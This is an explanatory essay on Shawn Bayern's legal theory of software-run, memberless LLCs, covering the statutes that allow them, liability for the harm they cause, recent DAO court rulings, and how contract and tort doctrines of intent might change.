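# Shawn Bayern on how law should regulate autonomous entities

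## The company without owners, and how Bayern's view developed

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that company law in the United States already lets software run a legal entity that has no human owner. Bayern first made the argument in a short 2014 essay about Bitcoin and developed it most fully in a 2021 book, *Autonomous Organizations*. According to *Shawn Bayern CV* (Bayern, 2026), Bayern earned a computer science degree from Yale and worked on software there for four years before earning a law degree from Berkeley. The software included the Central Authentication Service, a login system that universities around the world adopted. Since then Bayern has mostly taught contracts, torts and the law of small business organizations, and the work on autonomous entities stays close to those subjects.

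Bayern's arguments belong to private law, which governs dealings between individual parties. Its main branches are contract, property and tort, a tort being a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring someone, for which the victim can sue. *Autonomous Organizations* uses "legal person" for anything, human or not, that can hold basic legal rights and duties. In practice, this means making contracts, owning property, suing and being sued, or acting as an employer or an employee. Different legal persons can have different sets of these capacities. Bayern (2021) pointed out in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'* that corporations cannot marry and human beings cannot merge. The argument does not cover companies' constitutional rights, such as free speech, or whether a machine is conscious or deserves rights. Bayern counts this narrowness as an advantage because the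 same legal technique can serve a billing program or a hypothetical thinking machine without anyone having to measure its intelligence.

The limited liability company, or LLC, is the legal person that matters most here. Its owners, called members, are not liable for its debts merely because they own it. They run it under an operating agreement, which they need not file with the state and which can override much of the LLC statute. The policy of Delaware's LLC act is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Corporation statutes are less flexible because they still presuppose shareholders.

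### Agreements as algorithms

The company is half of Bayern's argument, and the other half is a claim about agreements. Bayern traces this claim in part to a colleague who did not know how much their employer paid them. A bulk computer process was due to raise salaries, so quite possibly no human knew the amount of the colleague's rise. Bayern told the publisher's interviewer that the rise was still binding. An employer that commits to paying whatever a calculation yields owes the result, whether or not anyone has looked at it.

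In the book, Bayern makes the same point starting from ordinary contract terms, such as a seller's promise of 500,000 sporks if the supply is adequate. He observes that a programmer would see this as an if-statement, an instruction that runs only when a test comes out true. Contract law doesn't limit how complicated the test can be, as long as it is verifiable, meaning roughly that a court could establish the result. The parties can therefore agree to do whatever a particular program outputs. Older arrangements are already similar. A trust that pays for the care of a dead owner's cat is a procedure that people carry out by hand, and electricity companies send binding bills that no person has reviewed.

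In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern calls agreements "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning alike in structure. A later paper uses the grander phrase "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". Both phrases are stronger than the argument requires, because it needs only that an agreement can adopt a program's output, not that every agreement is itself a program. Bayern's own comparison in the book also shows a difference between agreements and programs, since courts supervise the performance of contracts while an operating system supervises code.

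Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replies that modern courts enforce far vaguer agreements, and that drafters can make such contracts as definite as they like. This reply seems sound for a simple program with a fixed rule, but it is harder to assess for a system that chooses its own tasks.

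An agreement also needs a party to bind. American agency law treats a computer program as the tool of whoever uses it, so software operating under an ordinary contract always acts for an existing person. Bayern intends the LLC to serve as the software's own party to the agreement.

### The zero-member LLC

To use the technique, a founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a named software system determines, transfers to the company the equipment and intellectual property that the system needs, and then leaves. If the law allows the company to continue, it now has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the program's decisions. It can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and it is subject to the same regulation as any other LLC. The software may be as simple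 as an automated escrow agent, which holds money until the parties to a deal have done what they agreed to do.

The last step is difficult because many states base their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), under which a company must begin winding up after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, noticed that the act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot waive, and that the 90-day limit is not on the list. On that reading, the limit is a default rule that a founder can waive in the operating agreement.

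Letting a company go without members for a short time has an obvious use. In Bayern's example, a family company loses its last parent, and the children have thirty days to decide whether to become members. But the drafters may never have considered a company that stays memberless permanently. "Perhaps this is an oversight," Bayern writes of the missing entry in the list.

New York law supports the technique more firmly. Its statute allows an LLC to go without members for 180 days or any "other period" that the operating agreement provides, as Bayern, Burri and colleagues note in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017). The statute expressly permits the agreement to vary the limit, so nobody has to infer that permission from an omission in a list. It is still open to question whether a "period" can last forever.

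Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on the statutes, disputes the whole reading, arguing that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that a statute's definitions do not override its working rules. In 2017, Bayern and colleagues wrote that they knew of no litigation over the British versions of the technique. In the 2019 essay, Bayern predicted that courts are "unlikely to oppose" companies without members, based on statutory wording and the history of business law. By 2021, Bayern was writing that zero-member LLCs "are already possible today", while granting that in law "everything is subject to dispute".

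One favourable state might be enough, because a founder can choose where to form the company. Under the internal-affairs doctrine, that state's law applies to the company's internal governance even when the company does business elsewhere.

### From an exploratory essay to a position

Bayern took some years to say whether any of this is a good idea. The 2014 essay is mostly about what had become practical. Bitcoin allowed a program to hold and spend money without a bank account in some person's name, and Bayern imagined a network of vending machines whose software pays people to restock them. Nearly thirty years earlier, Meir Dan-Cohen had described a corporation that buys back all its own shares and so becomes ownerless. Bayern thought digital money and the LLC had made something similar easy to create. On the merits, Bayern calls the analysis "exploratory" and says it is "too early to offer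 definite normative opinions".

Bayern still offers a few opinions. Ownerless software might sell for less, since it need not make a profit. A state could offer the form in return for an annual fee, an electronic address for receiving lawsuits and the payment of court judgments. Bayern also suggests changing the liability rules to give developers a reason to use an LLC at all. Because he had just declined to take firm views, these suggestions carry less weight than what he wrote later.

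The next article came out in 2015, and a European journal reprinted it in 2016. It extends the technique from Bitcoin to any system whose state an agreement can refer to. Bayern also adds a variant for states that require an LLC to have members. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, so the rule about memberless companies does not apply. Bayern again argues that, under existing law, autonomous systems may be able to emulate many of the private-law rights of legal persons.

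Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* responded to the article from the standpoint of Swiss law, and a two-day symposium followed in Munich in 2016. That exchange led to a 2017 paper by Bayern, Häusermann and four other scholars, which tested the idea against German, Swiss and British law. "We do not aim here to be normative," they write, and they take no position on whether such entities are socially desirable. Their examples are a cloud-storage service that runs itself and a perpetual digital archive whose founder does not trust people to look after it.

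American law looks unusually permissive beside German and British law. German scholars have argued since 1915 about the *Keinmann-GmbH*, a limited company that has lost its last member. A few think it can last indefinitely, but the prevailing opinion is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. In Britain, a limited liability partnership without members could not make filings that a member must authenticate, and the registrar might eventually strike it off, so Bayern and his co-authors advise keeping at least two members. Rules about memberless companies exist to deal with a company's last days or with a handover to heirs. Bayern and his co-authors therefore question whether the American technique should rely on such rules for a change as large as giving an artificial intelligence legal personality, but they leave the question open.

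In 2019 Bayern returned to the American statutes to defend the reading against Scherer. Bayern expressly sets policy aside, calling the benefits and dangers of autonomous entities "a topic for another time", and does not address whether legislatures should amend the LLC statutes or whether fraud becomes too hard to police when no human intends anything. But Bayern does not exclude policy entirely. Bayern thinks the objectors' own moral and policy assumptions are "probably incorrect", and remarks that in a common-law system nobody can easily predict what courts will do without asking what good policy would be.

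The sources also differ somewhat on how easily lawmakers could prevent autonomous entities. According to the essay, legislatures could repeal the statutes in due course if they had the will. But Bayern (2019), in a summary for an Oxford law blog, says that preventing such entities would take "nothing short of a fundamental overhaul of business law". Both claims can be true, because repealing one provision on memberless companies is simple, while founders could still use the cross-ownership variant or appoint members whom the operating agreement leaves powerless.

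Bayern takes a position in the 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*. In the preface, Bayern still disclaims any proposals for novel statutes and presents the work as a description of existing law, but also promises to explain how autonomous organizations "can and should influence legal doctrine and policy". One chapter is entirely about their advantages. The recommendations are aimed at courts and private-law doctrine more than at legislatures. The most important is that private law should give less weight to intent. Bayern also asks how the law should respond when, after decades or centuries, an operating agreement that nobody can easily change no longer fits its circumstances.

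Bayern argues that a company without owners could be useful because it would let people make binding commitments. A philanthropist may want grants to follow fixed criteria after death, without relying on employees who might prove corrupt or incompetent. A publisher may want to assure its authors that an independent program, rather than the publisher, will decide who can license their work. In each case, an existing person wants an algorithm to have binding legal effect and to be beyond its creator's control. Bayern considers such arrangements "likely to be useful and adaptive and unlikely to be intractable or dangerous". Bayern offers these hypothetical examples only as suggestions, so they show why someone might want such an entity, but not that it would work well.

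Vermont and Wyoming have passed statutes for technology-based companies. Bayern finds practical support in these statutes and describes them as "almost" safe harbours for the book's techniques. They are evidence that some legislatures do not object to the techniques, but they could also be a sign that lawmakers thought ordinary LLC law was not enough.

### Law over code alone

Bayern is nevertheless skeptical of replacing law with software. *Trusting organizational law* (Bayern, 2025), published in *Regulation & Governance*, challenges the proposal that blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and similar systems, could substitute for company law. The proposal's appeal is that nobody would have to trust a manager or an intermediary. Bayern objects partly because, in developed countries with established legal systems, building the technical machinery is likely to cost more than choosing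 and trusting a third party, even allowing for the risk that the third party will serve itself.

The second part of the answer holds even if the calculation comes out the other way. Governing by algorithm alone brings what Bayern calls "formalism costs", and organizational law can reduce them because it draws on long experience of how organizations operate. Bayern would have the founders of a decentralized project opt into organizational law and let it govern how the code relates to the organization's real-world rights. In 2014 he had used the zero-member LLC to give software a way into the legal system, but by 2025 he was treating the legal system as a reason not to rely on software alone.

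The preference was already visible in the book. Bayern recalls "the DAO", an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Although the system was supposed to need no trusted humans, a fairly small group of people altered the course of the blockchain to reverse the theft after a hack compromised the fund's money.

Bayern has since extended the argument to a dispute over new statutes for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), in which holders of digital tokens vote and software carries out the result. *Foundations of Decentralized Organizations* (Werbach, Micheler and Kremer, 2026) introduces a volume in which Nina Raiser defends the special legal forms that several states have created for DAOs. She is concerned that courts have treated some DAOs as partnerships, which exposes every participant to unlimited liability for the organization's debts. Bayern's chapter in the same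 volume argues that organizational law should stay neutral about technology and that existing forms are adaptable enough. He prefers to address the liability problem with an ordinary LLC.

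## Who pays when an entity without a human owner causes harm or breaks a contract

Limited liability protects an LLC's members, but it also limits who has to pay someone the company has injured. This limit matters more when software runs the company and no one owns it. Bayern addressed the problem most directly in a few pages of the 2014 essay, which discuss who might be liable when an autonomous system does damage.

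### The possible defendants

The company itself is the obvious defendant. Bayern thinks a zero-member LLC can commit torts and break contracts, and that courts can hold it liable, just as they can a conventional LLC. If such a company owns a network of vending machines and its software fails to pay a supplier, the supplier can sue the company and collect from its assets. A customer injured by a machine can do the same. Torts that require intent are harder to apply to a company with no people running it, but negligence is easier because it depends on whether conduct fell short of reasonable care.

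The designer may be liable too. Bayern would apply ordinary negligence law to someone who sets an unreasonably dangerous system in motion. Forming an LLC would not prevent this, because an LLC does not protect people from liability for their own torts, a point Bayern thinks people too often misunderstand. A developer who never tests a drone's collision sensor has personally been careless, whoever owns the drone. In practice, the developer can be hard to find. When Bayern was writing, nobody had identified Bitcoin's creator, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto.

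Other people may keep a dangerous system running after its designer has left. Bayern suggests that they too could breach a duty of care to the system's victims. For example, a firm might breach this duty if it kept recharging and repairing delivery drones after several crashes.

Bayern doesn't extend this liability to the developers of Bitcoin, even though Bitcoin lets the software pay its bills. He thinks their connection to the harm is probably too remote for tort law, which limits liability for distant consequences. They may not even be a factual cause of the harm, since it might have happened without any one developer's contribution. Bayern gives no test for the many businesses that fall between the repair firm and Bitcoin's developers, such as a cloud company that rents computers to the drone software. Presumably a cloud company that had ignored warnings about the drones would be more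 likely to be liable than one that knew nothing about them.

Liability for breach of contract is harder to assign when nobody has formed a company. Bayern suggests that the designer's liability could extend to breach of contract, because the law treats a program as a tool a person uses to communicate an offer. This reasoning works well for a retailer that uses ordering software, but less well for a designer who released a program years ago and gains nothing from its dealings, since a supplier that contracts with the program may never have thought it was dealing with the designer.

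If no responsible person can be found, Bayern would let courts proceed against the software. He sees "no reason" why an informally organized system should not be sued in its own right, provided that someone could enforce the judgment. Officials might break into the computers that run the system and seize the private cryptographic keys that control its digital money. Bayern admits that suing software seems "conceptually strange" but thinks procedural rules should serve practical goals. Nobody would find it strange for the authorities to stop a dangerous machine to protect the public, and Bayern thinks judges probably already have the power to issue similar orders in a private dispute.

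The proviso about enforcement is hard to meet because, as Bayern points out earlier in the same essay, software can hide its physical location relatively well. A right to sue would be of little use against a program that keeps its money in digital currency on computers nobody can find.

### The bargain with the state

Bayern would therefore prefer designers to use a legal form. Under the 2014 bargain, the state would recognize a company in return for its paying an annual fee, providing a digital address for lawsuits and paying court judgments. A company that did not pay its judgments could not go on operating.

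The digital address provides a way to notify the program of a lawsuit. A court could sign its message cryptographically so that the software could verify it. The software might then hire a lawyer, much as it would pay someone to refill a vending machine. In 2014 Bayern thought artificial intelligence was probably not yet good enough for a program to respond appropriately to a lawsuit, and most official communications were not in a form that software could use.

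Bayern says these terms are extremely close to what states already require. LLC statutes typically demand a physical address and an agent who can accept legal papers, and Bayern calls the difference between a mailing address and email "just a technical detail". That is fair about the address, but the duty to pay judgments is a more important part of the bargain, and it comes with no requirement that the company hold a minimum amount of money or carry insurance.

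Bayern later became more cautious about making legal recognition depend on registration. In *Implied Organizations and Technological Governance* (Bayern, 2023), he imagines a DAO that raises money to buy a piece of memorabilia and gives the piece to a museum, which promises to look after it to a certain standard. The museum then breaks its promise, and the DAO has never registered as a legal entity. Bayern grants that registration may be a reasonable trade, in which an organization alerts the legal system to its existence and gets some legal benefits in return. But he thinks it would be wrong for the museum to escape its contract on what amounts to a technicality.

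Bayern would let courts recognize many unregistered organizations as legal persons. This is more lenient toward badly advised groups than the 2014 bargain, but it also weakens that bargain somewhat, because an organization that can already make and enforce contracts has less reason to register.

### Why Bayern does not treat software as an agent

Agency law might seem a simpler way to decide who pays. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who is often responsible for what the agent does. An employer, for example, pays for torts that an employee commits in the course of the job. If a program were an agent, its principal would pay for the harm it caused.

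Bayern rejects this approach in a section of the book called "The Unsuitability of Agency Law for Software". The table of contents lists three headings under it, on the ambiguities of agency law when applied to algorithms, the uncertain identity of an algorithm's principal, and the complexity of liability. Bayern's underlying reason, given in the chapter *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency* (2020), is that most agency law translates very poorly to algorithms, which lack intent, reasonable understanding and legal personality.

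The scope of a human agent's authority depends partly on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, and a simple billing program has no such understanding. It may also be unclear who the principal is when one firm wrote a delivery program, a second leases it, and a third runs it on its computers. And an employer's liability normally starts from a tort by the employee, but a program that is not a legal person cannot commit a tort.

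Bayern relies on the law of agreements rather than agency law to hold the company responsible for what the program does. The operating agreement makes the program's output the company's own decision, so the company is directly responsible, and nobody has to establish whether the program was acting for it. Agency law still applies to the people the company hires. If its van driver runs someone over on a delivery, the company is liable as any other employer would be.

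Where no such company exists, the law treats the program as its user's tool, and the user is responsible for a malfunction, just as with any other tool. Bayern has kept this view as chatbots have improved. In *False agency in artificial intelligence*, Bayern (2025) argues that the language models and chatbots of the time are not usefully thought of as agents and pose little challenge to traditional agency law.

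### An illustration with a delivery drone

Bayern mentions a drone that collides with someone's car but gives no figures. Suppose the collision causes $400,000 of injury, and the drone belongs to a zero-member LLC that has $150,000 and no insurance. If a court finds the company liable for the full amount and the company pays everything it has, $250,000 remains unpaid.

If the designer was negligent and can pay, the victim can recover the $250,000 from the designer in a state that applies joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer. Many states instead divide damages by fault. If a jury there blamed the company and the designer equally, each would owe $200,000. The company could pay only $150,000, so the victim would lose $50,000 even if the designer could afford to cover it.

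If the designer took reasonable care, the victim bears the $250,000 loss, unless someone else was at fault, such as a firm that kept repairing drones it knew to be dangerous.

Without an LLC, the result depends on whether a court can reach the software's money. Suppose the software holds the same $150,000 in digital currency and nobody is using it as a tool. If officials can seize the keys, the same people bear the remaining $250,000 as before. If they cannot, a negligent designer owes the full $400,000, but if the designer was careful, the victim gets nothing. The table assumes joint and several liability and a designer who can pay.

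| Situation | Company or software pays | Designer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC, negligent designer | $150,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| LLC, careful designer | $150,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| No LLC, money seized, negligent designer | $150,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| No LLC, money seized, careful designer | $150,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| No LLC, money out of reach, negligent designer | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
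| No LLC, money out of reach, careful designer | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |

The LLC makes the first $150,000 easier to collect but doesn't affect the other $250,000. Collecting that depends on whether the designer or someone else was careless.

#### Companies that cannot pay

An ordinary delivery company with $150,000 would usually leave the same shortfall, which results mostly from limited liability, a rule the law already accepts for other companies. But a company without owners removes one of the usual remedies. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" and make a company's owners pay its debts, for example when the owners have abused the company form, and a zero-member LLC has no current owners to pursue.

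Bayern has not written much about this. The index to Bayern's book lists veil piercing on two pages, one of them in a section headed "Apparent Problems That Aren't Really Problems", and has no entry for insurance or for companies with too little capital. In a footnote to *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern quotes an official comment on a model nonprofit statute, saying that courts have pierced the veil of nonprofit corporations too, though the drafters expected fewer types of cases because members of nonprofits mostly don't expect financial gain. This suggests that the remedy does not depend entirely on someone having a share of the profits. A court might use it against a founder who deliberately underfunded the company or still secretly controlled it, but it would not help against a founder who had funded the company honestly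 and left.

The bargain with the state does not cover the shortfall either. A company that must pay its judgments to stay in business can hand over its $150,000 and close, leaving the victim $250,000 short. Closing the company would at least stop its drones, but the threat of closure may not make it more careful beforehand, because a program responds to such a threat only if its designer wrote it to do so. The law professor Lynn LoPucki warns that criminals would exploit entities of this kind, but an honest founder can also underestimate the cost of a crash.

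Compulsory insurance would address the problem more directly. With $400,000 of cover, the victim in this example would be paid in full whether or not the designer was careless. A legislature could require it of everyone who flies delivery drones, including companies with human owners. That would fit Bayern's general preference for rules that do not single out a technology, and it would also cover harm caused by ordinary underfunded companies.

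#### A reward for using an LLC

Bayern noted in 2014 that a selfish developer might have little reason to set up an LLC, since the LLC would not remove the developer's own liability. He suggested that future LLC statutes might treat liability "incurred by an electronic agent" as vicarious rather than direct. The LLC would then protect the developer from that liability, as it protects members from its other debts.

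In the drone example, if the statute protected a negligent designer, the company would still pay $150,000, but the designer would pay nothing and the victim would bear $250,000. The designer's reward for registering would come out of the victim's compensation, and the designer would have less reason to test the collision sensor.

The proposal takes up a single sentence in the essay and can be read more narrowly. The statute might cover only harm that results from the software's own choices and leave the designer liable for careless design. Victims would lose much less under this reading, but developers would also have much less reason to register, because careful designers were never liable in negligence. The narrower rule might still help people who use the software, since the law treats them as responsible for their tools.

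The wording also fits poorly with Bayern's later work in *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency*, where he blames "casual speech and conceptualism" for the popular notion of electronic agents. The suggestion seems one of the weaker parts of the 2014 essay. If a legislature adopted it, insurance would be the natural condition.

### What courts have done with blockchain organizations

Since 2014, courts have begun to decide who is legally responsible for organizations that claim to run on software. The leading cases involve DAOs, and they are only partly comparable to cases about entities without a human owner because all of these DAOs had human participants.

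The first came from a phishing attack on bZx DAO, which ran a service for trading and lending with digital tokens. Users lost their cryptocurrency and sued for negligence. *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that in March 2023 a federal court in California ruled that people who held the DAO's governance tokens could be members of a general partnership. That would make each of them potentially liable for the whole loss. The court looked for the usual signs of a partnership. *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*, by the law firm Dechert, lists these as a right to take part in management, a sharing of profits and losses, and contributions to the business. The token holders could vote on how to run the DAO and on whether to distribute its assets among themselves.

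The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, won a default judgment against Ooki DAO, the successor to bZx DAO, because Ooki DAO did not defend itself. According to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, the court accepted that the regulator had alleged enough facts to show that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association under California law. Under the test set out in Frost Brown Todd's *Not So Fast Holdings in Commodity Futures Trading Commision v. Ooki DAO* (2024), at least two persons must have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Case law adds that the group must operate under a common name and that fairness must require the law to recognize it.

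The judgment is fairly close to what Bayern had suggested, since it let a plaintiff sue an informal organization under its own name. But it is weak evidence of how courts would decide a contested case, because no defendant argued the other side.

The Lido DAO case is more useful because someone did argue that there was only software to sue. Lido lets people earn rewards for committing their digital currency to the running of the Ethereum blockchain, and it keeps a percentage. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and sued over the sale of unregistered securities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) that a company called Dolphin CL defended Lido by arguing that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management".

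The court rejected this in November 2024. Eric Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, quotes its conclusion that the alleged actions were those of "an entity run by people", about 70 of them employees. The court also wondered how Dolphin could have standing to appear on behalf of software code. It held that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership, and that three large early investors could be partners because of their role in governing the DAO. Goldman points out that because every token carries a vote, it is hard to say which of the other holders are partners and which are merely investors.

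The bZx and Lido rulings do not establish that anyone must pay, because they came at an early stage, when a court asks whether the plaintiff's allegations would be enough if true. The Lido case was still going in September 2025, when the court found that the right to move it to private arbitration had been lost through delay, according to Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends* (2025).

Bayern wrote in 2023 that most DAOs "probably are not" general partnerships, though two people who set up a simple DAO to run a business for profit, and file no papers, have formed one. He was not arguing that participants should have unlimited liability. He thought the law covers DAOs even if nobody classifies them, because tort and criminal law already apply to harm that people cause through them. In his view, decentralization mostly makes enforcement harder, as it does on the dark web.

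The rulings do affect the incentive problem from 2014. If an unregistered business with two solvent partners had owned the drone, the partners would personally owe the remaining $250,000, even if neither had been careless. That is a strong reason to form an LLC, and it doesn't require reducing a negligent designer's liability. Werbach and colleagues report that most DAOs now have some centralized elements, and that the most prominent development is the use of legal entities such as Cayman foundations and Swiss associations, partly to protect participants from personal liability. They also mention work by Kara Bruce, Christopher Odinet and Andrea Tosato on DAOs in financial distress, which suggests that highly decentralized organizations may struggle to act quickly enough for bankruptcy proceedings. So a legal entity can protect its participants without making it easy for creditors to collect.

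If a lone designer releases software and walks away, neither the partnership test nor California's test for an association would obviously apply, because both require at least two persons. The software might then be what Bayern calls "legally nothing", and a victim would have to pursue the designer, the people who keep the system running, or whatever money a court could seize. In the Lido case, the court found that people were running the organization, and so avoided the question of whether anyone can sue software alone.

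## What contract and tort law would have to change

In the preface to *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern writes that contract, tort and property law should give "significantly less attention" to the intent of legal actors, a change he thinks would fit other desirable trends in modern law. He discusses intent for about twelve pages in the sixth chapter, then turns to operating agreements that no longer fit their circumstances.

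### Torts that depend on a state of mind

A person commits battery by intentionally touching someone in a harmful or offensive way. Intent includes knowing the contact is substantially certain to happen. A person commits fraud, roughly, by making a false statement while knowing it is false, or without caring whether it is true, so that someone relies on it and loses money. When software runs a company, a court may find that the contact or false statement occurred but that nobody intended it.

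Suppose a delivery robot owned by a zero-member LLC pushes aside a pedestrian who is blocking the sidewalk. Negligence law may cover a broken wrist, but it usually gives the pedestrian nothing if the push is only humiliating, because it requires actual harm. Battery also covers contact that is merely offensive, but it requires intent. A court that cared less about intent could ask whether the push was an unreasonable way to treat a pedestrian. Bayern discusses battery alongside negligence and the work of torts scholar Stephen Sugarman, who has argued that the law could do without battery as a separate tort.

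Bayern spends more of the chapter on fraud. For example, an LLC's software might sell used vans and advertise one as having done 40,000 miles when it has done 140,000. If the designer programmed the system to understate mileage, the buyer can sue for fraud. But if the system learned by itself that low figures sell vans, nobody has lied. The buyer could still sue for breach of warranty, or ask a court to cancel the sale because the statement was false and important. However, the buyer would lose the additional remedies available for fraud, such as punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish.

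The concept of intent is already hard to apply to conventional companies. At a car dealership, a mechanic may know a van's true mileage while a clerk who doesn't know it writes an advertisement that misstates it, so neither knowingly makes a false statement. Agency law helps by treating much of what employees learn in their work as known to the company, and Bayern cites its rules on notice when discussing fraud. Those rules are little help if the company has no employees who know the relevant facts.

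In the same place, Bayern treats knowledge and recklessness as sufficient for intent, and both are easier to look for in a machine than purpose is. A court could ask whether the company's records contained the true mileage and whether the system checked them before advertising the van, without deciding whether software can want to deceive anyone.

A company's knowledge is harder to determine when the truth is only implicit in its data. The van seller may hold service records from which a careful reader could work out the real mileage, though the software never did. In discussing fraud, Bayern addresses implicit knowledge and cites the halting theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish running. A court therefore could not sensibly define a company's knowledge as everything its software might eventually work out. It could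 ask what a reasonable seller would have checked, but that test is close to negligence. Bayern also cites the rule on negligent misrepresentation, which requires only carelessness about the truth.

Other scholars would keep intent but interpret it differently. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts routinely infer intent, impute it and even treat it as a fiction to decide whom to blame, so legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state. On this view, a court could infer an intention to deceive from the van seller's pattern of advertisements, which might reach Bayern's result with less disruption to existing doctrine. But Gervais and Nay would attribute a system's conduct to identifiable human principals, and a founder creates a zero-member LLC so that no such person remains in charge. Even if the designer is easy to identify, they may have left years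 before the first false advertisement.

### Misunderstandings and mistakes in contracts

Contract law needs to change less, because courts usually ask how a reasonable person would have understood the parties' words. But some doctrines Bayern discusses, such as misunderstanding and unilateral mistake, still depend on what a party knew or believed.

In a misunderstanding, the parties attach different meanings to the same term. If a program orders 500 tons of steel, its code may use metric tons while the supplier means the American ton, which is about a tenth lighter. If one side had reason to know what the other meant, a court will generally enforce the other side's meaning. If neither did and the difference matters, there may be no contract. A court can still ask how a reasonable steel buyer would have read the order and whether earlier messages should have revealed the problem, even though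 a program doesn't mean anything by "ton" in the way a buyer does.

A unilateral mistake is one party's error about a basic fact. Suppose a company's software offers a $4,000 vending machine for $40. A human seller who mistyped the price could often escape the contract if the buyer had reason to know of the error. But if the software did exactly what its code required, it is unclear who was mistaken, or who should have noticed if the buyer is also a program. In discussing mistake, Bayern mentions the flash crash, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading played a part. A court could avoid the question of who believed what by asking whether the price was so far from the market price that a reasonable trader would have suspected an error.

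James Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the 'Objective' Theory of Contracts*, argues that the law has no reason to enforce the output of language models when it is entirely disconnected from anyone's subjective intent. Bayern's example of the automatic pay rise partly answers this objection, because the employer had chosen to be bound by the calculation. A founder who adopts an operating agreement makes a similar choice. The answer is weaker when two ownerless companies make a contract decades after both founders have gone. There is still a practical reason to enforce that contract, since workers and lenders may depend on it, but this reason has little to do with what the founders intended.

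Bayern addressed a narrower worry in his 2018 chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Private Law", published in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Woodrow Barfield and Ugo Pagallo. He later cited the chapter as his response to Lauren Scholz's objection about indefinite contracts. His 2021 book draws on the chapter, and its main recommendation is to reduce the role of intent.

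### Punishing bad intent

Intent also distinguishes a dishonest seller from a careless one, and many people would say the law should keep considering it for that reason. Someone who lies about a van's mileage is more blameworthy than someone who misreads the dial, and deserves a heavier penalty. If courts considered only the false figure and the buyer's loss, both sellers would pay the same.

Bayern discusses this problem in a short section, "Punishing Bad Intent". His general position answers it at least in part. He wants the law to give less attention to intent, which leaves room to punish a person who uses software to cheat. And where no person meant any harm, there is nobody to condemn. Suppose the van company has $150,000 and a court awards one buyer $100,000 in punitive damages. The award leaves less for the next buyer to collect and takes nothing from anyone who chose the deception.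 It might deter other founders from releasing carelessly built software, but having to compensate buyers can also provide some of that deterrence.

The objection is stronger against a general change in the law. Bayern usually prefers rules that don't depend on technology, but a rule that gave less weight to intent for every seller would also benefit people who cheat. A court could compensate victims in all cases without requiring proof of intent, and keep punitive damages for cases where a person meant to deceive. That seems the most defensible version of the recommendation, although it is more modest than "significantly less attention" suggests.

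Bayern returned to the theme in "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law", an article in the journal *Laws* that Florida State University College of Law announced in July 2026 (*Professor Shawn Bayern*, 2026). The title broadens the subject from intent to the law's general focus on human beings, and describes that focus as in decline. This takes up the preface's remark about wider legal trends. Bayern lists the article among his shorter works and has a forthcoming chapter called "Superintelligence and Private Law Reasoning".

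### Instructions that outlive their purpose

Bayern describes a philanthropist who wants grants to follow fixed criteria after death, but those criteria may become outdated. Suppose the program may fund only research on one disease, and doctors later eradicate it. The program would keep funding research that nobody needs, and nobody would have the power to change the criteria. Bayern accepts that an algorithm can "become stale in view of real-world changes", a risk that founders have to weigh against the risk of human corruption.

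Property law has long tried to limit control by the dead. Under the rule against perpetuities, roughly, a future interest in property is void if it might not take effect within 21 years of the death of some relevant person who was alive when the owner created it. The rule is so difficult that a California court held in 1961 that a lawyer who misunderstood it had not committed malpractice. Bayern (2021), in *Business Law Beyond Business*, sees little reason to rely on an ancient English rule that concerns identifiable property and that many states have sharply restricted. He would address control by the dead directly in the statutes on organizations. The present law is inconsistent, since courts in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania disfavor contracts that last forever, yet statutes in both states let companies last forever.

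Bayern treats dead-hand control as a more serious problem in the article than in the book. In the article, he calls it the capability "of most concern". In the book's chapter *The Advantages of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he puts it under the heading "Apparent Problems That Aren't Really Problems". There he also discusses conservation easements, which are lasting restrictions on developing land, so some dead-hand control may be worth having. The two views are compatible if courts have good enough tools for the bad cases.

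#### Changed expectations

The first tool comes from disputes in small companies whose shareholders cannot easily sell their shares. Hodge O'Neal, a leading expert on such companies, thought that perhaps the best guide to a just solution was the shareholders' reasonable expectations, including those that developed later with everyone's agreement. One federal appeals court took account of an agreement made 100 years after the company's charter.

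Bayern would adapt this approach to autonomous software. If hackers make the software produce results far from what anyone could reasonably have intended, a judge could hold that the operating agreement never gave those results legal effect. The question can come up in a contract dispute between the company and a supplier, so no member has to bring a case. But a supplier that dealt honestly with the hacked company could lose the benefit of its contract. The ruling would also still depend on a form of intent, because the judge has to ask what a reasonable founder would have expected.

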